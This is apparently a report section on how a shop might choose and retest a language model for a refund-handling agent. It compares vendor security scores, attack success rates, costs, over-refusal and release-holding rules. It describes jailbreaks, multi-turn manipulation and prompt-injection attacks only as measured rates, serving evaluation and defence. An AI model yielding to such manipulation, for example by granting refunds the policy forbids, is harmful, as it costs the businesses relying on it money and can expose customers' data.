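In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use open-weight models from China. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

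Airbnb uses Chinese models for much the same work as the shop's planned support agent. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has publicly said it prefers Qwen to American models because it is "fast and cheap", according to an earlier letter from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China. Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States, which helps keep customers' data from reaching China but doesn't make the models harder to manipulate.

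A cheap model can also take a long time to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, said companies will always ignore security for a lower upfront cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That is one critic's opinion, and three companies are too few to show how others choose. The chairmen are also mostly worried about espionage, dependence on China and cyber attacks, rather than customers persuading a chatbot to give them a refund.

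A model's country of origin is a poor guide to that second kind of risk. In August 2026, two Chinese models, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax M3, were in the top ten for F5's CASI security score. The American model Grok 4.5 had the lowest score, 45.20 (F5 Labs, 2026).

One reason resistance gets little attention may be that it is harder to assess than price. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models, and notes that they have to assess qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define. Resistance to manipulation is one of these qualities. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, and found that these developers make agents reliable through the design of the whole system. A team that works this way may expect the surrounding software to handle manipulation, and choose the model for other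 reasons.

Comparison sites have also encouraged buyers to overlook security. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offered a tool that recommends models according to the buyer's priorities across "intelligence, speed, and cost", with no option for security.

### What they buy

Purchases are better evidence of what buyers value than the reasons they give, and much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, according to data cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), even though open models reached about 90% of their performance. The closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for the open ones.

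By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, although their absolute usage was still growing. This share is not quite comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out closed models from other companies, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that open-weight models received only about 15% of developers' spending on OpenRouter, though their share of tokens was roughly three times that. Developers sent cheap models a lot of work but still spent most of their money on expensive ones.

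Price alone also seems to explain little about which models are popular. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If that trend held for larger differences, a model that cost 90% less would have only 12% to 16% more usage. Such a gap is realistic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. But the trend compares different models, and better ones tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. A developer choosing between two similar models may respond to price much more strongly.

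OpenRouter's customers are also atypical. YipitData, which sells spending data, describes them as likely to be price-sensitive and quick to switch, while large enterprises still prefer frontier models. Companies that run a model themselves, like Airbnb, don't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

A company that pays more for a Claude model also gets more capability, so these figures don't show what buyers would pay for resistance alone. GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, is a better comparison. In March 2026, F5 Labs ranked it second for performance, with 49.8% against 53% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its CASI score was much lower, at 37.56 against 96.61 for Opus.

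GLM-5 was nevertheless becoming more popular. F5 Labs attributes this partly to its price. An entry-level plan offered about three times as much usage as Claude Pro for about 55% of the cost, or roughly 5.5 times as much usage per dollar. F5 gives no sales figures and sells protection, so this is only suggestive. It also doesn't show that buyers judged the risk acceptable, because many may never have seen a security score.

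Most applications use a single model. On OpenRouter, only 35.8% use two or more. If an application's only model is easy to manipulate, the weakness affects every conversation.

### Setting a minimum

A developer who considers security needs a way to combine it with the other criteria. F5's August figures are a useful example because they cover security, performance and cost for the same ten models.

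| Model | Security (CASI) | Performance | Token price | F5's composite | F5's cost of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 59.9% | $60.00 | 0.83 | 61.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.62 | 41.7% | $12.00 | 0.75 | 12.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 23.7% | $6.00 | 0.68 | 6.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.68 | 56.3% | $30.00 | 0.79 | 31.69 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 94.65 | 37.8% | $3.35 | 0.72 | 3.54 |
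| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.18 | 33.7% | $4.20 | 0.69 | 4.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.37 | 16.6% | $5.25 | 0.62 | 5.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.68 | 17.6% | $1.45 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.56 | 45.6% | $14.00 | 0.73 | 15.46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 89.79 | 44.4% | $1.50 | 0.72 | 1.67 |

The token prices are calculated from F5's other figures, as explained below.

The simplest method is to reject every model below a minimum level of security and choose among the rest on capability and price. A low price or high capability then can't make up for a serious weakness. FAR.AI proposes a similar minimum for model developers. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, consists entirely of defences that other developers already run in production.

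Choosing the minimum score is difficult. A minimum CASI score of 90 would keep GPT-5.6 Terra and reject MiniMax M3, even though their scores are less than a point apart. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by almost five points between July and August, so a one-point difference means very little.

A minimum based on the application is easier to defend. Suppose the shop expects 50 hostile conversations a month, loses $200 each time one succeeds, and can tolerate losses of $1,000 a month. The highest acceptable attack success rate (ASR) is then 1,000 / (50 × 200), or 10%. The upper end of the confidence interval should be below that figure, not just the measured rate. With 250 test conversations, a model that fails 6% of the time would qualify because its interval reaches about 8.9%, but one that fails 7% of the time would narrowly miss because its interval reaches 10.2%.

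### Adding the criteria into one score

F5 combines security and performance in what it calls the risk-to-performance ratio. F5 describes this as a guide to the trade-off between a model's safety and its performance but doesn't give the formula. The following formula is inferred from the published numbers:

$$\text{composite} = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{security score}}{100} + 0.4 \times \text{performance}$$

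The formula reproduces all 20 entries in F5's two August lists. Those entries are consistent only with a security weight between about 0.600 and 0.602. At least two older entries don't fit. For example, F5 listed Qwen3.5-397B at 0.77 in May, but the formula gives 0.71. These may be errors in the table.

With these weights, one point of security is worth 1.5 points of performance, whatever the application does. That rate decides which model wins. MiniMax M3 is 20.7 points ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on performance and 7.61 points behind on security. If security has weight $w$, MiniMax M3 has the higher composite as long as

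$$20.7\,(1-w) > 7.61\,w$$

which is true until $w$ passes about 0.73. F5's weight of 0.6 therefore puts MiniMax M3 ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68, while a weight of 0.75 would put Haiku 4.5 ahead. Nothing in the data shows which weight is right for a refund agent.

This comparison also uses CASI, which is mostly a static test. MiniMax M3 was not in August's top ten for ARS, which uses attackers that adapt. The older MiniMax M2.7 was, scoring 83.09 to Haiku 4.5's 90.61. With those scores, the ranking of these two models reverses at a weight of about 0.66.

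Security has the larger weight in the composite, but performance has more influence on the ranking because the ten models in the table are within about 8 points of each other on security and spread over 43 points on performance. As a result, the composite has a rank correlation of 0.93 with performance and 0.52 with security. It still penalises very weak models: Grok 4.5, with a performance of 53.8% and a CASI score of 45.20, would get about 0.49. Among models that are already fairly secure, however, the composite mostly reflects capability.

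F5's other combined figure, the cost of security, is less useful. F5 describes it as the current cost of running the model relative to its CASI score. Again, the formula is inferred:

$$\text{cost of security} = \frac{\text{token price}}{\text{security score}/100}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a cost of security of 6.16 when calculated with its CASI score and 6.62 with its ARS. Both figures imply a price of $6.00, which is probably the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. The July figure for Claude Opus 4.8 implies a price of $30. F5 Labs gives its output price as $25, which leaves a plausible $5 for input.

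The ten models rank in the same order by cost of security as by token price. The most expensive model costs about 41 times as much as the cheapest, while the best security score is only 1.09 times the worst, so dividing by security barely affects the comparison. A model with Grok 4.5's security score and a price of $2 would get 4.42, which looks better than Haiku 4.5's 6.16.

Price changes also affect a model's cost of security. Claude Sonnet 5's cost of security fell from 19.34 in July to 12.29 in August, mostly because its implied price fell from $18 to $12. A 4.5-point rise in its CASI score accounted for the rest.

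### Removing models that others beat on everything

A developer can avoid choosing weights by comparing models criterion by criterion. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form a frontier, and any sensible choice should be on it, whatever the developer's priorities.

F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5 as the top of the frontier of capability and security in July, because it was the most capable model with a CASI score above 90. F5 Labs notes that strong security scores had usually come from smaller or more conservative models.

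In the August table, Nemotron-3 Ultra dominates two models. It is more secure, more capable and cheaper than both Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4 Mini. The other eight models are on the frontier, from GPT-5.4 Nano at $1.45 to Claude Fable 5 at $60. With three criteria, a model can easily be best at some combination of them, so the method removes few candidates.

Discarding models that others dominate on CASI can also remove the wrong model. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest ARS of any model in August, at 92.33, so it would be a strong candidate for an application that faces persistent attackers. If ARS is used instead of CASI, none of the ten models F5 lists dominates another. A developer should therefore compare models' resistance to the kind of attack the application faces before discarding any of them, and ignore differences smaller than the test's margin of error.

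### Putting everything in money

The remaining method is to estimate what each model would cost the application in total:

$$\text{monthly cost} = Nc + HpL + Nfv$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations a month, and $c$ is the model's cost per conversation. $H$ is the number of hostile conversations, $p$ is the ASR, and $L$ is the loss from each successful attack. The last term covers honest customers, where $f$ is the share of conversations the model gets wrong and $v$ is the cost of putting one right. Strictly, it should count only honest conversations, but nearly all conversations are honest.

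The formula replaces arbitrary weights with quantities the shop can measure or at least estimate. Capability and over-refusal both affect $f$, because customers whom the model misunderstands or wrongly refuses will need a member of staff. Latency also affects $f$ if slow replies make customers give up and phone instead.

Its main weakness is that the shop may not know $H$, and some losses are hard to express in money. The shop can estimate the cost of a wrongful refund, but revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner could do enormous harm. A minimum standard suits harms like that better than an average does, so the shop could set minimums for them, remove any clearly dominated models, and use expected cost to choose among the rest. A weighted score adds little to this, although it can help in drawing up a shortlist.

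### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Security scores that ignore over-refusal understate $f$. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 is meant to correct this. It covers 56 models and uses five tests. Four are public tests, adapted from FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and the fifth is Artificial Analysis's own.

The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, because the harms it covers are so serious. If it is an ordinary weighted average, then

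$$S = wR + (1-w)C$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $C$ is the compliance rate on harmless ones, and $w$ is more than half. A model that refused everything would still score $w$.

Changing the weight $w$ can again change which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 92% and answers 95%. If $w$ is 0.6, the second model scores higher, with 93.2 against 87.4. If $w$ is 0.8, the first scores higher, with 93.2 against 92.6. A shop whose customers are nearly all honest should look at the two rates separately, because the second model would wrongly turn away far fewer of them.

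Artificial Analysis plots both the Safety Index and the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence. The refusal-rate plot matters because a more intelligent model could get a better index score just by recognising harmless requests better. That would benefit customers, but it would not show that the model is harder to manipulate. Ren and colleagues' warning about safety tests that partly measure capability applies here too.

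For its index, Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their vendors' own endpoints, but runs open-weight models locally, without any system that classifies requests as unsafe. This realistically simulates someone trying to misuse each model, but it puts open models at a disadvantage when the buyer plans to add guardrails.

The index is a weak guide to how well a model resists persistent attackers, because its first version tests only common adversarial techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones for later. Gray Swan, by contrast, uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks to test the safeguards of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse.

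The index also covers few of the harms that would worry the shop. It concentrates on content that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, cyber attacks or child abuse. Coverage of malicious tool calls, sycophancy and data protection is planned for later versions. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the index's list of risks and also make models, but they had little chance to favour their own models because the harms chosen are so widely condemned.

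To measure $f$, the rate at which a model wrongly refuses honest customers, the shop needs to include genuine refund requests in its test. Small differences in $f$ matter because there are so many honest customers. If one model wrongly refuses an extra 1% of 100,000 monthly conversations and each mistake takes $5 of staff time, the mistakes cost an extra $5,000 a month.

### The price of reasoning mode

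Reasoning mode makes only some models more resistant, but its price is easier to predict than its effect. Vendors normally charge for intermediate reasoning as output, and output tokens typically cost four to eight times as much as input tokens, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025). An extra 2,048 tokens of reasoning therefore cost about as much as 8,000 to 16,000 tokens of input, more than many complete customer-service chats contain.

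Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, with an average of six calls to the model in each. If every call uses 2,048 extra tokens, reasoning mode costs:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Extra cost per call | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | 0.2 cents | about $1,070 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about $5 | 1.0 cents | about $6,140 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 5.1 cents | about $30,720 |

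The DeepSeek and Opus prices come from F5 Labs. The Haiku price is an estimate that splits the $6.00 implied by F5's figures between input and output.

Reasoning also makes the customer wait longer for an answer. At 100 tokens per second, 2,048 tokens of reasoning take about 20 seconds, and at 50 tokens per second they take about 41. An agent that makes several calls before it replies can add this delay each time, so the customer could wait an extra minute while the shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and issues a refund.

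This delay depends on the hosting provider as well as the model. Li, He and colleagues measured open-weight models on commercial hosting services in late 2025 for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). They argue that buyers should compare particular providers' endpoints, because price, delay and speed vary between providers and over time. The shop should measure the delay on the service it plans to use, at the times of day when its customers are most active.

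Reasoning only when money is at stake would be much cheaper. If 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve a refund and the model reasons only on the call that decides it, the extra cost for Opus 4.8 falls from about $30,720 to $256. But the attacker may already have won concessions in earlier turns, when the model was not reasoning, and those concessions would still be in the transcript. A test with reasoning on throughout would not reveal this weakness, so the shop has to test the exact setup it plans to use.

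### When the safer model pays for itself

Return to the shop's two candidates, one with an ASR of 25% and the other with an ASR of 11%. Each successful attack costs $200. The safer model costs $2,400 more for 100,000 conversations a month, or 2.4 cents per conversation. If the models serve honest customers equally well, the safer one pays for itself when the number of hostile conversations reaches

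$$H^* = \frac{\text{extra cost}}{L\,(p_1-p_2)} = \frac{2{,}400}{200 \times (0.25-0.11)} \approx 86$$

That is fewer than one conversation in 1,100. The break-even share stays the same for a larger shop, because the extra cost and the number of hostile conversations both grow with traffic. "Hostile" here includes honest customers who keep pressing for a refund the policy doesn't allow.

Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point:

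| Assumption changed | Hostile conversations needed per month |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| The agent can refund at most $50 | 343 |
| The safer model wrongly refuses 250 more genuine requests, at $5 each | 131 |
| The safer model fails to resolve another 1% of all conversations, at $5 each | 265 |

A small difference in how well the models serve honest customers can therefore matter more than the difference in price. The measured ASRs are uncertain too. If they came from 250 test conversations per model, the 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21 points, and the break-even point could be between 58 and 163.

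The calculation also assumes that each hostile conversation is about a different refund. If a determined customer has three chats about one $200 order, the shop can lose the money only once. The safer model then saves about $57 per customer, so it pays for itself only if the shop has about 43 such customers a month, more than the 20 in the earlier example.

The same formula works for reasoning mode. Suppose reasoning cuts the weaker model's ASR from 25% to 12.5%. At Opus 4.8's prices, using it on every call would pay for itself only above about 1,230 hostile conversations a month. If it were equally effective when used only for refund decisions, the threshold would fall to 11 a month.

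The shop can estimate its number of hostile conversations from last year's disputed refunds, and only needs to know whether that number is likely to be above or below the break-even point. But the weaker model may attract more attacks, because people who discover that an agent gives away money tend to tell others. Choosing the safer model wastes at most $2,400 a month if hardly anyone attacks, while choosing the weaker one loses an extra $28,000 to successful attacks if hostile conversations rise to 1,000 a month. A shop that is unsure whether it is above the break-even point should therefore favour the safer model. It should also keep the refund limit low, since 1,000 attacks on the safer model would still cost $22,000.

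## Keeping the choice valid as models and tests change

A security ranking soon goes out of date. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led F5's list of static scores (CASI). By early December, F5 Labs (2026) ranked Claude Haiku 5.5 first with a score of 94.90, and three of the top five models had not been on the August list. Scores also change for models that stay on the list, because of changes to the model or the test.

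### An open-weight model whose score moved

Qwen3.5-397B helps separate these two causes. It is an open-weight model that Alibaba released in February 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), and published weights don't change by themselves. Its CASI score still fell by almost 15 points in one month and had recovered by August. The table compares it with the only other models that were in F5 Labs' top ten in all four months.

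| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

One possible cause is a change in how a host runs the model, such as a new filter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Alibaba's own hosted version separately, as a closed model, in *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*. F5's first table, in February 2025, named the service through which F5 reached each model, but later tables don't. The token price implied by F5's figures stayed at $4.20 in all four months, which suggests that F5 kept using the same service. In any case, a change at Qwen's host can't explain why the Anthropic and OpenAI models' scores also changed. Scores fell for every model listed in both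 May and June, and rose for every model listed in both July and August.

New attacks are a better explanation for the fall. F5 Labs adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library each month, and in June 2026 it also added a new kind of prompt injection called Topic Bridge (F5 Labs 2026, June commentary). It attributed an earlier drop of 12.5% in average scores, in August 2025, to a new set of attacks. It has not given a cause for the June drop, and its notes describe the Qwen models as declining in June and improving in July, as if the models themselves had changed.

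The August rise is harder to explain. That month F5 added another attack, which had succeeded 86.7% of the time against GPT-5 in its inventors' tests, so scores should if anything have fallen. Instead, Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 to 70.28, and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, from 46.58 to 74.65. F5 doesn't explain the rise, but it probably dropped some older attacks or changed its scoring.

Qwen ranked fifth in May and June and sixth in July and August, but a developer who required a CASI score of at least 90 would have accepted it in May, rejected it in June and July, and accepted it again in August. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same month. Rankings can also shift. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from tenth to fourth between May and June while its score fell.

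Even F5's general conclusions have changed. In October 2025, the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast scored 10 points higher than the version without reasoning, and F5 concluded that reasoning improves security. In June 2026, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 and the version without reasoning scored 51.95, and F5 concluded that reasoning makes models easier to manipulate. F5 also cited the reasoning version's high cost of security, but the figures for both versions imply the same token price of $8, so the high cost only reflects the low score.

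### Changes under the same name

One model's score can change sharply while others stay stable. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) compares scores from February to May 2026. Six Claude releases with dates in their names each varied by less than 2.5 points. GPT-5 varied by 29.9 points and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 55.7, which F5 attributes to vendors updating a model without renaming it. That is plausible, but F5 offers no direct evidence of the updates, and a new attack can also affect one model much more than others.

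In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days. According to F5 Labs, the model came back with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak that prompted the order in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. Tests from before the suspension were therefore run on a different service with the same name. A shop that relied on Fable 5 would also have needed a replacement at once, which is a good reason to keep a second model tested and ready.

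A developer who runs an open-weight model avoids surprise updates and suspensions. But the vendor can't repair the developer's copy, so a jailbreak that works on it will keep working until the developer adds a filter or changes the model.

### Errors in F5's older tables

F5's tables need checking before they are used to study trends in its scores. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's and includes GPT-5.4, which OpenAI didn't release until March 5, according to Epoch AI. In its original February commentary, F5 Labs (2026) described MiniMax M2 as moving into the top tier, but the model isn't in the table. F5 probably overwrote the February scores by mistake.

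The top-ten lists also leave out models that qualify, so a model's absence is weak evidence about its security. *The Small Model Cliff* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.43 for April, which would have put it first, but that month's list omits the model.

The scores for resistance to adaptive attackers (ARS) are probably far less steady than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 had exactly 94.57 in every list from November 2025 to June 2026, and Phi-4 had exactly 87.34 for a year. Retesting with adaptive attackers would almost certainly have produced small differences, so F5 most likely carried the old results forward.

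The performance figures have shifted too. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 41.7% in January to 23.7% in July, probably because the underlying benchmarks became harder. F5's composite of security and performance therefore can't be compared over time either. These problems don't undermine the Qwen series, because F5's monthly notes repeat the May, June and July scores.

### A routine for retesting

F5's *The authority trap* (2026) describes its scores as "not permanent safety certifications" and recommends reassessing a model after a vendor update, a change of settings, or any major change to the application. Because vendors don't always announce updates, the shop should also run a small test every month.

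The shop first has to record the exact model version, the hosting service, any guardrails and all the settings it held constant in its original test. It should request a dated version of the model where the vendor offers one, although the vendor's filters may still change. The automated attacker and the judge are usually language models too, so they can also change. To check the judge, the shop can keep some old conversations and have the judge score them again. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones by more than they usually do between runs, the judge has changed.

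The shop also needs a set of attacks that it never publishes, because vendors can train their models against public ones. In July 2025, F5 reported that Crescendo, a well-known attack, had become much less effective, while two of F5's own attacks still worked well. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard because vendors block the exact wording of popular attacks, but the underlying method often still works in a new form.

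A private set gets old, so each round should add fresh attacks. The shop should then run both sets on its current model and on any model it might switch to. Suppose it gets these attack success rates (ASRs):

| | Private set, last spring | Private set, now | Fresh attacks, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| New model | not tested | 6% | 21% |

The current model's rate on the private set is the same as before, so the service has probably not changed. But the fresh attacks work better than the old ones, so the shop's losses could rise even if it changes nothing. The new model resists the old attacks much better than the current model does, but not the fresh ones, perhaps because its vendor trained it on attacks similar to the old ones. If the shop had tested only the new model, and only with fresh attacks, it would have compared 21% with last spring's 11% and wrongly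 concluded that the new model was much weaker.

The same run should again include genuine refund requests, because an update that blocks more attacks can also block more honest users, as Fable 5's new filter did.

### When to hold a release

Before testing, the shop should decide how much worse a new model may be. With the 50 hostile conversations a month and $200 losses assumed earlier, accepting at most $500 a month in extra losses allows the ASR to rise by 5 percentage points. The shop should then hold the release unless

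$$(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})+1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})+p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n}}<0.05$$

where $n$ is the number of independent conversations with each model. The left side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase.

On the fresh attacks, the new model did 2 points worse. With 500 conversations per model, the upper end of the interval is about 7 points, so the shop would keep its current model for now. If 1,500 conversations gave the same rates, the upper end would be 4.9 points and the new model would pass. This rule requires evidence that the new model is not much worse before the shop switches, which makes sense when the current one works. If the new model is much cheaper or better with honest customers, the shop can allow a larger increase.

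The shop can hold a release only while the old model is available. In early 2025, Google appeared to withdraw Gemini 2.0 Pro while F5 was still testing it. The shop should therefore start testing a replacement well before its current model's retirement date. If it has to switch before the tests are finished, it can lower the refund limit in the meantime.

### Cisco's proposed rules

Conley and Chang propose three rules based on Cisco's study of closed models. One is to publish attack success rates for each of the five multi-turn strategy families with every release. This would help buyers, because a model with a low average rate can still be weak against one strategy.

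Cisco would also test each release on the three attack techniques and three subjects with the highest single-turn ASRs, and consider holding the release if any of those six ASRs rises by more than 3 percentage points. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn ASR, 2.11 points.

That margin is too small for this purpose because it applies to one model's result on all 2,006 prompts, whereas the rule compares two releases. If each release faced a new sample of 2,006 prompts, the margin for the difference would be about 2.11 × √2, or 3.0 points, which is as large as the rule's threshold. Each technique or subject also covers only some of the prompts. If one covered 200 prompts and had an ASR of 27%, close to the average for the worst subjects, the margin for the difference would be about 8.7 points. An unchanged model would then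 appear to worsen by more than 3 points about a quarter of the time. With six independent checks like this, at least one would raise a false alarm about 82% of the time.

Cisco's checks overlap, and using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the noise, so the real rate of false alarms may be much lower. Still, a developer should base the threshold on the number of prompts in each group. All six checks also use single-turn prompts, so a model could become much weaker in conversation and still pass. The shop would do better to track its own worst multi-turn cases, such as customers who repeatedly dispute the same order.

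Cisco's remaining rule calls for a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. This flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR (7.89%). Claude Opus 4.6 passes with a multi-turn ASR about twice as high (16.20%), because its single-turn ASR was 3.6%, a gap of only 12.6 points. A model that failed 70% of the time on both tests would also pass, because the rule depends only on the gap between the two ASRs and not on how high they are.

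Nova 2 Lite would still be worth reviewing because of its high single-turn ASR, rather than the gap, since 34.05% of single prompts succeeded and a real attacker could use them. A developer should set a separate maximum for each rate and treat a large gap only as a sign that one test can't replace the other.

### What vendors disclose

Vendors publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has released some of the figures a buyer needs. As mentioned earlier, the ASR for Opus 4.6 operating a computer ranged from 17.8% to 78.6%, depending on the number of tries and the safeguards. These figures cover repeated attempts, but not a customer who argues for 20 turns.

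These figures also show why buyers can't directly compare one card with another. If OpenAI or Google reported 40% for ten tries, buyers couldn't tell from them whether its model was more or less resistant than Anthropic's.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found this problem across leading developers. They rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, their methods were not standardised, and their results were often too vague to guide policy. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, even for a danger as serious as biological weapons. Conley and Chang add that Anthropic's public risk reports concentrate on catastrophic capabilities and don't break down results by type of attack.

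The 2025 review is older than any model a buyer would now consider, so buyers should check the current cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tests reported in two cards will rarely share the same tasks, attack budgets, safeguards and judges, so the cards are more useful for deciding what to test than for ranking vendors.

### What standards and the law require

Several public frameworks call for adversarial testing, but none of those described below requires the multi-turn tests this kind of buyer needs. The descriptions of the American and European rules draw mainly on Conley and Chang.

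| Framework | Whom it addresses | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile | Organisations that build or use AI | Adversarial testing as part of measuring risk | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Organisations managing AI and cybersecurity risks | Managing AI risks together with other cybersecurity risks | Still forthcoming in May 2026 |
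| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Robustness and cybersecurity, including testing | Law, applying from December 2027 |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Developers of the most capable models | Safeguards against known jailbreaks for weapons and cyber attacks | Voluntary |

Frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, give a buyer a reason to ask for test results but don't specify how many turns or tries a test should allow. According to Conley and Chang, the EU law doesn't either. A vendor could therefore cite a single-turn test as evidence of adversarial testing. Cisco sells security products and wants others to adopt its reporting format, but the omission is still a real problem for buyers.

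Article 15 applies only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used to hire people or assess creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably isn't one. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model usually counts as the tool's provider, so it can't leave compliance to the model's vendor. Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime, which one test before launch can't show.

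FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is more specific, requiring that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks it covers reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing is no guarantee. A buyer can reasonably ask whether a vendor meets the standard. But version 1.0, like FAR.AI's leaderboard, leaves out attackers who adapt to the model's replies, so the buyer won't learn from the answer whether a customer can talk the model into a refund.

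Buyers therefore have to put the missing requirements in their contracts. The shop could ask for dated model versions, notice before the vendor changes a model or its filters, and enough time to retest before the vendor retires the old version. It should also ask for permission to run its own attacks, since the vendor's automated systems might otherwise flag the monthly test as abuse and suspend the account.
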